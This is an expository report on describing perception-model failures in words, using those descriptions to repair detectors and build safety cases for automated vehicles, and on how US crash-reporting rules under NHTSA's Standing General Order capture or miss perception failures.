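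Almost all of the reweighting must therefore have come from the equal starting weights, which make a group of 50 objects count as much as a group of 5,000. This gives rare marked objects more influence, but it also changes the balance between people, bicycles and all other classes, which is unrelated to the sentence. Training a version with groups based on class alone, at the same learning rate, would show how much the sentence added. The scores also cover all bicycles together, so they do not show whether the partly hidden ones improved most.

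### How much the words contributed

LADDER's results allow a broader comparison with methods that don't use descriptions. For each hypothesis about which feature a classifier relies on, LADDER marks the images that have that feature, builds a balanced set from held-out data and retrains the classifier's final layer on it to produce a separate repaired classifier. For a new image, it uses the classifier whose hypothesis best matches the image.

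Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy on the worst-performing group in each dataset, such as waterbirds on land or patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. The table includes DFR, which also retrains the final layer on balanced data but relies on human labels for the groups.

| Dataset | No repair | JTT | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 69.1% | 84.5% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
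| Hair colour (CelebA) | 62.2% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 60.3% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Mammograms (RSNA) | 69.8% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Mammograms (VinDr) | 45.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

JTT achieved 94% of LADDER's improvement on hair colour, 69% on birds and 56% on the VinDr mammograms, but made the RSNA result slightly worse. Much of the improvement on everyday photographs therefore did not require descriptions. The larger differences on mammograms may come from the language model's medical knowledge, but JTT and LADDER also use different data and retrain different parts of the model being repaired.

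DFR is closer to LADDER in these respects. LADDER still did better, even without human labels for the groups. Its hypotheses may have covered features that nobody had labelled, or having several repaired classifiers instead of one may have helped.

The team also tested four captioning models with the same repair method. Accuracy on the worst group ranged from 91.4% to 93.1% on birds and from 87.4% to 90.3% on hair colour. Better captions can therefore help, but in this test they added at most 2.9 points, compared with 20 to 30 points for the whole repair.

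Zhang and colleagues compared repairs based on slices from four methods. GH-ESD and LADDER define slices in words, while Domino and FACTS group images before describing them. On birds, all four repairs reached 88.9% to 90.4%, and the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On hair colour, GH-ESD reached 88.2%, LADDER 87.8%, Domino 82.7% and FACTS 60.0%.

The hair-colour result favours slices defined in words, but methods that find slices more accurately do not reliably produce better repairs. Domino and FACTS had the same precision at 10 on this dataset (0.90), yet their repair results differed by almost 23 points. LADDER also used its own repair procedure, while the other three methods shared one. None of these experiments isolates the effect of defining slices in words.

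### Why a successful repair does not prove the description

Suppose a detector improves after training that gives more weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. Many of these images also fit the benchmark experts' description, ridden or pushed bicycles seen from the front or back, so the training would help whichever condition caused the failures. The improvement would be evidence that the images were useful, but not that the failures occurred because the bicycles were partly hidden.

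For the same reason, the lower failure rate of the indoor robot that Gupta and colleagues retrained cannot confirm the causes on their list.

A developer can narrow down the explanations by training several copies of the detector on different sets of extra images. Each copy should get the same number of images, the same learning rate and the same weighting.

| Extra images | What an improvement would suggest |
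|---|---|
| Random bicycles | More data helps |
| Bicycles that the detector missed, whatever the reason | Hard examples help, if the gain is larger than with random bicycles |
| Bicycles partly hidden by a person, seen from the side | The description adds something, if the gain is larger than with missed bicycles |
| Ridden bicycles seen from the front or back | The experts' description is the better guide, if the gain is larger than with side views |

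This would show which description is more useful for choosing training data. To find out whether the condition causes the misses, the developer still needs to change it in a scene and rerun the original detector. A failed repair also doesn't disprove the description. If the detector deletes the bicycle's box because it overlaps with the person's, more training images may not help, even though the person causes the miss.

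### Damage elsewhere

A repair can make a model worse at tasks it previously handled well. In one experiment, HiBug2 took a classifier that often failed on white, sitting teddy bears and trained it further on 20 images of them.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error slices that share one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error slices that share neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

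The team attributes the drop in the last row to overfitting, which means the classifier adapted too closely to the 20 images. A small drop can outweigh a large gain if it affects many more cases. Suppose 1,000 images include 16 from the first row, 184 from the second and 800 from the third. The repair would correct about 10 errors and add about 30.

Ghosh and colleagues point out that methods focused on the worst group carry a similar risk. In the 2023 bird experiment, GroupDRO more than doubled accuracy on waterbirds on land, but accuracy on landbirds on land fell by more than five percentage points. The bicycle repair may also have worsened performance on other objects. Zhang and colleagues reported scores only for bicycles, so a developer would still need to know whether the new version misses more pedestrians.

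Mixing ordinary examples into the new training data reduces this risk. Before the repair, the developer should also set a limit on acceptable losses in performance, and give more weight to losses that would endanger people. Missing one more pedestrian in the vehicle's path matters more than correcting several errors on parked bicycles.

### What people can do with a sentence

Describing a model's failures in words lets people help decide how to repair it, which would be useful even if a method without words worked equally well. In LADDER, experts such as clinicians review the hypotheses before the repair, so they can reject any that make no medical sense. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore depends on the experts' judgement.

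People can also reject a correct description because it sounds irrelevant. HiBug2 proposed "is man-made object presented" as an attribute for photographs of bears. Although the attribute seemed to have little to do with species, the analysis found that one model tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something like a zoo fence. Reviewers should therefore see the error rates before they decide whether to reject a description.

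A sentence can also guide the collection of new data. For example, a company can send drivers to record bicycles behind pedestrians at busy crossings. A direction in an embedding space can rank existing images, but a driver can't use it as an instruction.

Finally, a developer can restrict the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, while the repair is under way. If a model "misses pedestrians in dense fog", the developer could suspend service in those conditions. A vehicle cannot avoid half-hidden bicycles in the same way, because it would first have to detect them. The developer could instead make the vehicle slow down near groups of pedestrians, or keep it off streets where bicycles and pedestrians often mix.

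## Descriptions of failures as evidence in a safety case

After repairing a detector or restricting where a vehicle may drive, a developer still has to convince other people that the vehicle is safe enough. Developers often do this with a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. A small part of one might look like this:

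- **Claim:** Missed bicycles do not create an unreasonable risk when the vehicle drives in the city centre at up to 50 km/h.
- **Argument:** The team knows the conditions in which the detector misses bicycles unusually often, and the vehicle slows down in each of them. In all other conditions, misses are rare enough to accept.
- **Evidence:** Miss rates for each condition, simulations of the slower driving, and results on a random sample of bicycles from the city centre.

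The sentence "the detector misses bicycles partly hidden by a person" belongs in the argument as one of the known conditions. It is a claim that needs test results to support it, so it isn't evidence. The argument's claim about "all other conditions" is harder to support because, by definition, nobody has described a failure in them.

### What the standards require

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers the SOTIF hazards mentioned earlier, which arise because the specification or the system's performance is not good enough. Its introduction gives the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example of a cause.

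ISO calls the specific conditions of a scenario that can set off such a hazard "triggering conditions". FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in an online glossary of automated-driving terms, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. A developer should record the sign (the condition), the mistake (the perception failure) and the braking (the hazardous behaviour) separately. If the system does not brake for most signs, "a road sign" is too broad a condition, and the developer needs to find out what was different about this one, such as its height or its position on a bend.

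Two further documents build on this approach. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both earlier standards to the AI components of road vehicles. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The table shows how each document deals with conditions that developers know about and those they don't.

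| Document | Known conditions | Unknown conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Identify triggering conditions, judge whether the system's response is acceptable, and test sensing, planning and actuation | Evaluate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Analyse the AI component's errors and their causes, and derive safety requirements | Collect data during operation and regularly re-evaluate the argument |
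| UL 4600 | Work through the standard's lists of topics | Treat the lists as incomplete and add whatever matters for the vehicle and its ODD |

None of these gives developers a complete method for finding triggering conditions. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024 Review* describes the aim of ISO 21448 as making the set of unknown unsafe scenarios as small as possible, which does not define when a team can stop. Wan (2025) notes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. The automated methods for describing failures could help fill this gap.

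The documents also leave much of the judgement to the developer and the assessor. In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee acceptably low risk, so the document focuses on how to build an argument for each project. When Underwriters Laboratories published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020, it noted that the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, adds that an independent assessor must audit the safety case but may work for the same company as the developer, and that the company need not publish the safety case.

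All three documents are the current editions, but ISO has marked its two for revision. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### How descriptions help to build the argument

A description can name a possible triggering condition in words that engineers and assessors both understand. The team then connects that condition to the ODD. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a taxonomy and a format for stating an ODD, so the team can check whether "heavy rain" in a failure description means the same as "heavy rain" in the list of permitted conditions. For the same reason, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* searches for weaknesses along dimensions that safety experts chose in advance.

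Some descriptions don't correspond to anything in an ODD. For "bicycle partly hidden by a person", the closest ODD condition might be the density of pedestrians, and a team that uses it as a substitute needs evidence that the two are related.

*The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* offers a more detailed vocabulary. It has three parts:

1. A **State Tree** lists the things that might affect perception under "self", "environment" and "target", along with variables that describe them, such as the density of the fog.
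2. A **Factor Tree** shows how these things combine into factors such as glare or motion blur, and how the factors affect a task such as detecting a car.
3. A **Perceptual Factor Model** estimates the result in numbers, for example the probability of detecting a car at a given fog density and light level.

For the half-hidden bicycle, the camera's height goes under "self", the person standing in front under "environment", and the bicycle's size and angle under "target". The factor is the share of the bicycle that the camera can't see. These categories would have helped distinguish the two competing descriptions of the bicycle failures in the earlier benchmark, because "partly hidden by a person" concerns the environment and "seen from the front or back" concerns the target. If the person is riding the bicycle, the team has to decide whether the rider is part of the target, so it notices the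 ambiguity before anyone collects data.

However, the trees do not establish what caused a failure. In one of Williams's examples, a detector missed a car in haze, and he lists motion blur, headlight glare and low light as factors that may have contributed. A developer would still have to vary these factors one at a time to find out which ones contributed.

Descriptions are also a starting point for test cases. ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers* was written for a language used to specify simulated driving scenarios. In its workflow, engineers state the context and then a hazardous condition that the simulator can monitor, such as being less than 1 metre from the vehicle ahead at more than 10 km/h. They also ask whether something else could cause the same outcome, such as a truck or motorcycle in place of an overtaking car. For the bicycle, they would ask whether a parked van hides it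 as well as a person does. If so, a test that hides the bicycle only behind people would be too narrow.

A description can also justify a restriction, which ISO 21448 includes among the measures for reducing risk. But a description that is correct about an association can lead to the wrong restriction. In the earlier example, a detector missed more pedestrians at night only because more roads were wet. A company that relied on the description "fails at night" might stop driving after dark. That restriction would be too strict, because it rules out dry nights, when the detector does well, and too weak, because it allows driving on wet days, when the detector does badly.

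Finally, descriptions make a hazard log readable. The log is a running record of known hazards and what the team has done about each. The invented entry below uses the earlier figures for 1,000 bicycles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Bicycle partly hidden by a person |
| Software | Detector version 4.2 |
| Measured miss rate | 40% (80 of 200), compared with 10% (80 of 800) for other bicycles |
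| Cause | Not established; the bicycle's angle to the camera may contribute |
| Possible hazard | The vehicle brakes too late when the bicycle enters its path |
| Measure | Slow to 20 km/h near groups of pedestrians |
| Test of the measure | Simulated crossings at 20 km/h; not yet complete |
| Status | Open |

An assessor without a background in machine learning can follow this entry and see that the cause of the failure and the effect of the slower speed are still open questions. A sentence such as "the detector fails because people block its view of bicycles" would present the cause as known and leave out the slower speed.

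### What a list of known failures leaves out

Suppose the log contains 20 kinds of failure and the team has dealt with all of them. This doesn't put an upper limit on the failures that remain, because a short list can result from either a good detector or a weak search.

With a random sample of failures from real driving, the team can roughly estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not on its list. Suppose the sample contains 60 failures of 20 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. If the team removed each failure in turn and listed the kinds found in the other 59, the list would lack the removed failure's kind in 12 of the 60 cases. That chance is therefore about 20% (the Good–Turing estimate). The estimate depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds, and it does not measure how dangerous the new failure would be.

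Testing on a random sample can provide an actual limit. Suppose a developer repairs the detector, tests it on 300 new half-hidden bicycles and finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If p = 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. A detector that misses one half-hidden bicycle in 100 would therefore pass the test about one time in 20, so a pass gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the miss rate. With no failures in n trials, the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01% takes 30,000. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

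A perfect score on 300 half-hidden bicycles is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because it doesn't rule out a miss rate of 1%. At that rate, a fleet that passes 10,000 such bicycles a day would miss 100 of them.

The trials must be independent and must not have been used in the repair. They must also represent the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, so 300 bicycles filmed in sunshine provide no limit for rain. When these requirements hold, the limit covers every cause of a miss, including causes that nobody has described, which is the main advantage of a random sample over a list.

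### From perception errors to crashes

Even a well-measured miss rate is not a crash rate. For a crash to follow, there must be a hazard on the road, perception must overlook it or detect it too late, and neither the vehicle nor anyone else must resolve the situation in time. For each kind of driving situation,

crashes per hour = hazards per hour × share overlooked × share of overlooked hazards that end in a crash.

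The vehicle's total rate is the sum over all situations, plus crashes in which perception worked but something else failed.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models this process in more detail. A simulated car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or driving freely between intersections, whether its speed is above or below 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The rates of movement between states are estimated from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. In a braking state, perception may detect the hazard at once or overlook it for a short time, and a late detection may lead to an accident. Accidents count as serious above 15 metres per second and as minor below it.

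In the first set of runs, the car responded perfectly to any hazard that it detected on time. The team then let perception fail in one situation at a time, with the same probability in each. Above 15 metres per second, failures during free driving added more to the risk of a serious accident than failures at intersections. At lower speeds, failures at intersections added more to the risk of a minor accident than failures during free driving.

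Exposure probably explains much of the difference at high speed. In the recordings, fast-moving cars braked hard enough to count as facing a hazard 2,870 times between intersections, but only twice inside one. The hypothetical figures below show how exposure and the chance of a crash interact when the perception system misses the same share of hazards everywhere.

| Situation | Hazards per hour | Share overlooked | Share of those that end in a crash | Crashes per million hours |
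|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, between intersections | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Fast, at intersections | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Fast, at intersections, with less room to recover | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 2 |

The last row shows that the order can change if an overlooked hazard is more likely to end in a crash at intersections. Popov and colleagues had no data on this probability, so they tried a range of values. Their recommendation to first improve perception in fast, free driving therefore depends on their data and assumptions. The recordings are also of human drivers, and an automated vehicle might brake in different places.

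The value of better perception also depends on the rest of the vehicle. When the car responded perfectly to every hazard it detected on time, reducing the share of overlooked hazards from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 made accidents about ten times less likely. In another set of runs, the driving policy, which decides how to respond to hazards, could fail even when perception worked. Varying the share of overlooked hazards between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 then had almost no effect on the likelihood of accidents, because driving policy failures caused most of them.

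A developer who halves a detector's miss rate on partly hidden bicycles can't conclude that crashes with bicycles will halve. Descriptions of failures can make models like this one more useful by showing which conditions to separate. Popov and colleagues expect their method could handle thousands of operating conditions. For example, "fast, free driving" could become "fast, free driving in fog", with its own hazard rate and its own probability of overlooking a hazard.

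### Explanations or measured performance

People disagree about how much weight explanations should carry in a safety case. Williams argues that structured explanations lead to fewer overlooked risks than ad hoc testing, focus data collection on the hardest conditions, and let a developer state which factors a safety case has considered. An assessor can then notice a missing factor, such as low sun, which a single accuracy score could not reveal.

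Popov and colleagues add a reason that applies before launch. A vehicle that has hardly driven has no crash record, so confidence in it has to come at least partly from another source, such as an explanation of how the vehicle can fail and what prevents each failure from causing a crash.

This argument is a convincing reason to include explanations, but a less convincing one to trust them. Williams did not test whether teams that use the trees overlook fewer risks. Descriptions can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice, as many of the students' descriptions were in the earlier study. A detailed tree built on such descriptions could make a safety case look more complete than it is.

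The case for relying only on measured performance starts from these weaknesses. Popov and colleagues do not go that far, but they give the best argument for it. In their view, statistics on driving and accidents should determine whether a vehicle is as safe as a model predicted. They add that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate precisely, the measured rate gives a more certain answer than feeding the same data into their model. A measured rate also includes failures nobody has thought of, and it does not depend on a theory of why the vehicle fails.

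The difficulty is the amount of driving required. Popov and colleagues take one accident per 100,000 hours as the average for drivers in Germany. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle does at least as well takes 300,000 hours without an accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day could do this in 300 days, which a large company could afford. Human drivers average hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatal accidents. If the average is 200 million, a fleet would need to drive 600 million kilometres without a death. Waymo reported in 2026 that it had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (about 320 million kilometres), but it collected most of this evidence while already carrying passengers. Each major software change also makes the earlier record weaker evidence about the current vehicle.

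A measured rate can also mislead when conditions change. Suppose a fleet drives 300,000 hours without an accident, and 1% of those hours are in fog. That record is compatible with an overall rate of up to one accident per 100,000 hours. But only 3,000 hours were in fog, so the rate in fog could be as high as one per 1,000 hours. If the company then expands to a city with fog 20% of the time, its record is compatible with up to one accident per 5,000 hours there, which is 20 times the original limit. The company would notice this only if someone had named fog as a condition that might matter.

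The company should therefore use measured performance to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Descriptions can help it choose what to measure and judge whether an old result applies to a new place. If a description conflicts with a well-designed measurement, the measurement should count for more. For example, a team that expected failures in fog but found none in 3,000 independent, representative encounters can treat the risk there as low. Likewise, a team that finds a high miss rate has to act on it even without an explanation.

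Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, propose basing the decision to launch on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback from operation and an open safety culture. Companies commonly begin with a small fleet and expand it if nothing unexpected happens, which limits the harm if the original safety case was wrong. This approach works only if they recognise unexpected events. A crash caused by a condition missing from the hazard log should lead to a new entry, new tests and a review of the argument, even if the measured crash rate is still below its limit.

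## What autonomous-vehicle incident reports must contain today

When an automated vehicle crashes in the United States, the company responsible for it often has to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA first ordered companies to do this in 2021, and the current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report facts such as what the vehicle hit and how badly anyone was hurt, but it does not have to report what the perception system detected.

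### Who reports, and which crashes

The order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names in it, including carmakers, suppliers of driving systems and operators of automated fleets. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Private owners and independent dealers do not have to report. A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

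The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system can do all of the driving in at least some conditions (Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale). A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must pay attention throughout.

A crash is a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can count as involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for a truck that is not there, and the car behind swerves into a cyclist and injures them, the robotaxi is involved because its braking contributed to the crash.

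The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A company must therefore still report the crash if the driver took control ten seconds before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the system rejected it.

What the company must report, and when, depends on the result of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
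|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, or an air bag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Only smaller damage, where the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Monthly | No report |
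| Only smaller damage, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The five days are calendar days and start when the company receives notice of the crash. Monthly reports are due by the 15th of the month after the company receives that notice.

These rules select crashes by their outcome, so they leave out many perception failures. A company does not have to report that its robotaxi failed to detect a cyclist and passed 20 centimetres away, or that it braked for a false object and the car behind did $600 of damage to its bumper. But if the same false object makes the robotaxi swerve into a post, causing the same amount of damage, the company must report it.

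NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the automated vehicle is stationary, but after reviewing thousands of reports, it considers minor collisions less likely to provide useful information. It also decided against requiring reports of near misses because they would create extra work for companies.

### What a company has to find out

A company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives information about one from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit. It must report the crash even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it, so an early report may contain an allegation that turns out to be wrong.

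The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency extended the deadline to five days partly because its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. Companies had also argued that a one-day deadline made inaccurate reports more likely.

Five days is still very little time to establish why a detector failed. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computing manager. An engineer can collect the basic facts in an hour, but is unlikely to have time to replay the sensor data, edit the scene and test whether a suspected condition caused the failure.

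If a company later receives materially new information about certain fields, including the written narrative, it must update a five-day report by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to take further steps to gather such information. The duty to update doesn't apply to crashes in the monthly category.

NHTSA expects companies to update only about 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving systems and 9% of those on Level 2 systems. If a company discovers a month after a crash that its detector had missed a cyclist, the order does not make clear whether this counts as materially new information for the narrative, since the narrative did not have to cover perception.

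### The fields on the form

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields on the previous version of the form. The current form has fewer fields, but it still covers the vehicle, the road, the crash and its consequences. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist who rides out from behind a pedestrian. Using the earlier definitions, the company's entries might include these:

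| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Automation system engaged | Automated driving system |
| Lighting | Daylight |
| Weather | Clear |
| Road surface | Dry |
| Crash with | Non-motorist: cyclist |
| Other party's movement before the crash | Non-motorist crossing roadway |
| Highest injury severity alleged | Minor |
| Within operational design domain | Yes |

The company would make the same entries in each of the following cases:

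- The detector never registered the bicycle.
- The detector registered the bicycle but placed it a metre too far to the side.
- The system tracked the bicycle correctly but predicted that the cyclist would wait.
- The whole system worked, but the cyclist appeared too late for any vehicle to stop.

The first two are perception failures, the third is a prediction failure, and the fourth may need no repair. None of the fields records whether or when the system detected the cyclist, how it classified them, or where it estimated they were. The weather and lighting fields describe conditions at the scene, not their effect on the sensors.

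The form's question about the operational design domain (ODD) comes closest to addressing perception failures. A crash inside the ODD might deserve more attention than one outside it, but the answer does not identify which part of the system failed. In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted more detailed ODD categories. NHTSA replied that these would complicate the form unnecessarily and that it could request the details in an investigation.

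The company must also state what kinds of data are available, such as video, a police report or the vehicle's event data recorder, but does not have to attach the data. An investigator who learns from the form that a video exists has to request it to find out what it shows.

### The narrative, and what the public can read

The narrative is a free-text field that describes what happened before, during and after the crash. A company may use it to explain what the perception system detected, but doesn't have to. When people asked for extra data on topics like traffic signals and congestion, NHTSA answered that companies can include relevant details in the narrative.

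A narrative can be accurate and still leave the failure unclear. An invented narrative for the crash above might read: "The vehicle was travelling at 20 mph when a cyclist entered the road from behind a pedestrian. The vehicle braked and made contact with the cyclist." The vehicle may have braked for the pedestrian, or the detector may have registered the cyclist only just before impact, but a reader might conclude from the braking that the system detected the cyclist. A lidar on the roof might have had a clear view of the cyclist, but the phrase "from behind a pedestrian" suggests that the pedestrian hid the cyclist from the sensors.

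This narrative describes only the scene, as a caption written from a video would. If the company added that the system first detected the cyclist 0.4 seconds before impact, someone could check that claim against the logs.

The public may not get to read the narrative. Companies can claim that three fields contain confidential business information:

- the version of the automation feature
- whether the vehicle was within its ODD
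- the narrative

To keep part of the narrative confidential, the company must put brackets around the specific words and send NHTSA a separate request with supporting reasons. NHTSA receives the full text, but the public version has a redaction notice in place of the bracketed words. The words remain confidential until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the request.

These three fields matter more than most for understanding perception. Only the narrative can describe what the system detected, and a company could argue that such details reveal how its technology works. Without the software version, an outside researcher can't tell whether two similar crashes involved the same detector or whether the detector was fixed before the second.

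### What researchers can learn from the reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, used the reports to compare human drivers with Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within their ODD. In its comments on the order, IIHS (2026) reports that it excluded 25% of the unique records because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than those that human drivers typically report to the police, which left about 165 of every 1,000 unique records.

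The order's new threshold for property damage may reduce this problem, but IIHS considers it unclear whether the new reports match police data. IIHS also found the narratives hard to interpret. "Minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes something more serious, such as a broken rear windshield. IIHS wants to keep the narratives because they help identify defects and help with targeted studies, although reading them is becoming impractical for studies of the whole database.

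Even perfectly written narratives would not show how often a system fails in a given condition, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. If a company reports eight crashes at night and two by day, but its vehicles drive 80% of their miles at night, the crash rate per mile is the same for both. Researchers therefore need the mileage in each condition to compare crash rates.

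The number of reports also depends on how much a company knows about crashes involving its cars. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. The problem is greatest for Level 2 systems, because private individuals own most of the cars that have them. A manufacturer may not learn of a crash, or may not learn that the system was engaged.

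It is also difficult to work out who was in control. Walford (July 2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new reports from Tesla, including one classified as a remote operator collision. IIHS wants the form to distinguish between a remote person who controls the vehicle directly and one who only assists it. If the remote person was steering, a crash into a visible object may not be evidence that the perception system missed it.

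### The 2026 renewal

US agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information of this kind. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) announced that it would seek to renew its approval for another three years. It proposed to keep the changes it had made in 2025. It received 14 comments, most of which supported renewal.

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, supported the renewal but criticised the redactions. It argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential, because researchers and the public use them to understand how the crash happened.

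Consumer Reports also objected that companies have to report only the crashes they learn about. It cited an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash when NTSB investigators contacted the company a month after it happened. Consumer Reports therefore wants any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report crashes.

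The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA had underestimated the work involved, because companies must review every crash they hear about to decide whether to report it. Under a separate reporting programme, companies submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022, though not all of these involved cars with driver assistance. Level 2 systems are also becoming more common, and about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with one that combines steering assistance and adaptive cruise control.

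The alliance wanted NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting altogether because the agency has other sources of safety data. NHTSA explains in its supporting statement why the main alternative, a set of reports that companies submit only quarterly, is a poor substitute. Those reports do not identify vehicles with automation, and they cover only a limited set of deaths and injuries, and only when someone has alleged a defect.

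NHTSA considered the comments and kept the order unchanged. The table shows how it answered the main requests.

| Request | Made by | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit redactions of narratives | Consumer Reports, IIHS | The law protects confidential information, and the order already limits what companies can claim; NHTSA will keep reviewing their claims |
| Require companies to look for crashes | Consumer Reports | The definition of notice already covers information from any source |
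| Require monthly mileage by location | IIHS | The order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies |
| End Level 2 reporting | Alliance | These reports have informed numerous investigations |
| Shorten the 30-second window to five seconds | Alliance | Thirty seconds allows for handovers and for confusion about who is driving |
| Allow five business days instead of five calendar days | Alliance | Companies can file early and update later |

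The broad definition of notice does not resolve the problem Consumer Reports raised. It covers every source from which a company hears about a crash, but does not require the company to collect data that would reveal one. Companies that monitor their vehicles closely therefore have more to report, and look worse in the raw totals, than companies that don't.

NHTSA also rejected independent verification of the reports because it would delay them and create more work. That argument is reasonable for an early-warning system, where a quick and partly wrong report can be more useful than a late and accurate one. But without independent verification, a company's narrative is not an established account of what happened.

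NHTSA sent the renewal to the Office of Management and Budget in May 2026. At that time, its web page listed no amendment after the 2025 one. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has promised to reconsider the 30-second window in the process.

### From a report to an investigation

NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to look into. It can then inspect the vehicle and the site, demand data from the company, open a defect investigation or request a recall. These steps can add a lot of information but still leave questions unanswered, as a recent case shows.

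In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which develops automated vehicles, after 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat each time. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists three kinds of behaviour that NHTSA cited:

- changing lanes into or in front of other vehicles
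- failing to slow or stop for vehicles that were stationary or moving slowly
- hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane

NHTSA compared reports and found patterns that a single report could not show. But each pattern describes how the vehicles drove, and several causes could explain it. For example, a vehicle that hits an object partly blocking its lane may have failed to detect the object, estimated its position slightly too far to the side, or detected it correctly but planned a path too close to it.

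In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles. According to the recall record, software before a certain version might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The record identifies the affected software and the hazard, which is what an owner or a regulator needs to check that the company has updated each vehicle. It does not specify whether the fault was in perception, prediction or planning.

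The same question arises with driver assistance. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai and its driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). "Crashes into stopped vehicles" accurately describes all five, but it is consistent with a detector that misses stationary vehicles, software that detects them but does not brake, or a driver who relied on the system too much.

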